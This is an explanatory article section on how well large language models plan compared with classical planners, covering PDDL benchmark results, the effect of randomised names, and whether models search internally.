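DeepSeek found that Monte Carlo tree search can improve a trained model's answers if a good value network already exists, and it cautions that its own failures do not prove such approaches incapable of producing good reasoning models. AlphaProof made a similar cycle of search and training work in mathematics, where Lean checks every step. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built Monte Carlo tree search into the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95% on mathematical tests, the best result for its size at the time, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. This is evidence that tree search can work in training, although a method that works at this size may not work for a model like R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

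DeepSeek trained R1 using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model learned to write longer chains of reasoning before answering, and the researchers describe the result as an ability to search within its own text.

### Models that write the whole plan

Language models planned poorly in early tests. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave nine models 93 problems in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning, each solved 63.4% and took about two minutes per problem. Both did well on Blocks World and on moving passengers in a lift, but badly on problems where tools and objects got in each other's way.

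The results changed within about a year. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems in the same size range as those in a 2023 planning competition. The 2026 version includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received the PDDL rules and the problem, two solved examples from other families and a list of common mistakes, and could not use any tools. A separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem. The best was Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition.

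The last column shows the results after the researchers replaced every name in the problem with a random string. This turns words like "drive" and "truck" into meaningless symbols, which makes no difference to a classical planner. Each family had 45 problems.

| Problem family | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
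| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Miconic (carrying lift passengers) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting data on a planet) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

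Gemini 3.1 Pro led overall, but its results varied widely between problem families. It solved 148 problems to Scorpion Maidu's 103 in the first four families, but only 97 to Scorpion Maidu's 131 in the last four. A user who knew in advance which of the three classical planners tested was best for each family would have solved 253. The progress between model generations is much larger than these differences. GPT-3.5 solved none of the same problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

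The models wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps for the lift problem. Plans this long require a very low error rate per step. If errors are independent, a model that gets a 200-step plan right half of the time makes about one mistake in 290 steps. The same success rate on a 1,729-step plan would require about one mistake in 2,500 steps.

The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds. DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory, and it solved 157 of the problems. It solved a larger share of similar problems (52% instead of 44%) when it wrote heuristics for a classical planner. Corrêa and colleagues judge that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the classical planners. Their comparison covers only satisficing planning, which does not require the shortest plan. Classical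 planners still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans.

### What the names contribute

Random names also affect weaker models much more than stronger ones. DeepSeek R1 solved 41% fewer problems with random names than with the original ones, GPT-5 26% fewer, Gemini 3 Pro 13% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) took 40 Blocks World problems with short solutions and gradually replaced the names in them. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved 27 with the original names, 19 with half of the names replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. The number of blocks, the possible moves and the shortest plans stayed the same. The additional failures came from malformed or impossible actions, so the model was failing to follow the rules rather than running out of time to search.

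*EvoPlan* (2026) reports that language models planning directly solved none of the problems with renamed vocabularies. Evolutionary search over a population of candidates solved 74% to 79% of them with the open model Qwen3-32B. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results leave room for a far smaller gain from external search.

Large problems remain difficult for some newer models. *PDDLCoder* (2026) found that DeepSeek v4 Flash did better planning directly than most methods in which the model translates a problem into PDDL for a classical planner. But direct planning failed on problems with more than 100 objects, where the model left out necessary actions or refused to produce a plan. The paper's own method, which also has the model write PDDL, did better than direct planning. Once the PDDL is written, a classical planner can use it to solve the problem as often as needed.

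### Do the models search internally?

A model that writes a valid plan may have compared many alternatives, or it may have followed a rule that reaches the goal without search. Corrêa and colleagues examined the reasoning text that Gemini writes before its answer. In Blocks World, the model often put every block on the table first, a rule that needs no search however long the plan becomes. The lift problem also has a simple rule: carry the passengers one at a time. Long plans for these problems are evidence that a model can apply a rule accurately hundreds of times, but they are weak evidence that it can search a large state space.

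Sokoban is a better test of search because a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and no known simple rule prevents this. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. But Gemini also failed on nine lift problems, where search cannot have been the difficulty. On large problems, a model can make an error or run out of output space.

The length of the written reasoning also limits explicit search. Gemini 3.1 Pro can write at most 65,536 tokens of reasoning. If it needed 20 tokens to describe and judge a state, it could examine about 3,300 states, which a classical program might do in a few milliseconds. Levin tree search is guaranteed to find a 100-step plan within 3,300 expansions if the policy gives the right action an average probability of about 0.97. A model could therefore solve such a problem with little search if its first guesses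 are nearly always right. It might also compare some alternatives inside the network without writing them down, so 3,300 states is not a firm limit.

Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently recognised Blocks World, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, and may have recalled solutions to similar problems from its training. It never recognised the other four families. Random names reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in total across the families it recognised, and by seven across the others, so recognition doesn't explain why it did so well with random names. It also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, although the state graph was the same size. It may have needed the extra text to keep track of meaningless symbols, or for more trial and error because the names no longer suggested what to do next.
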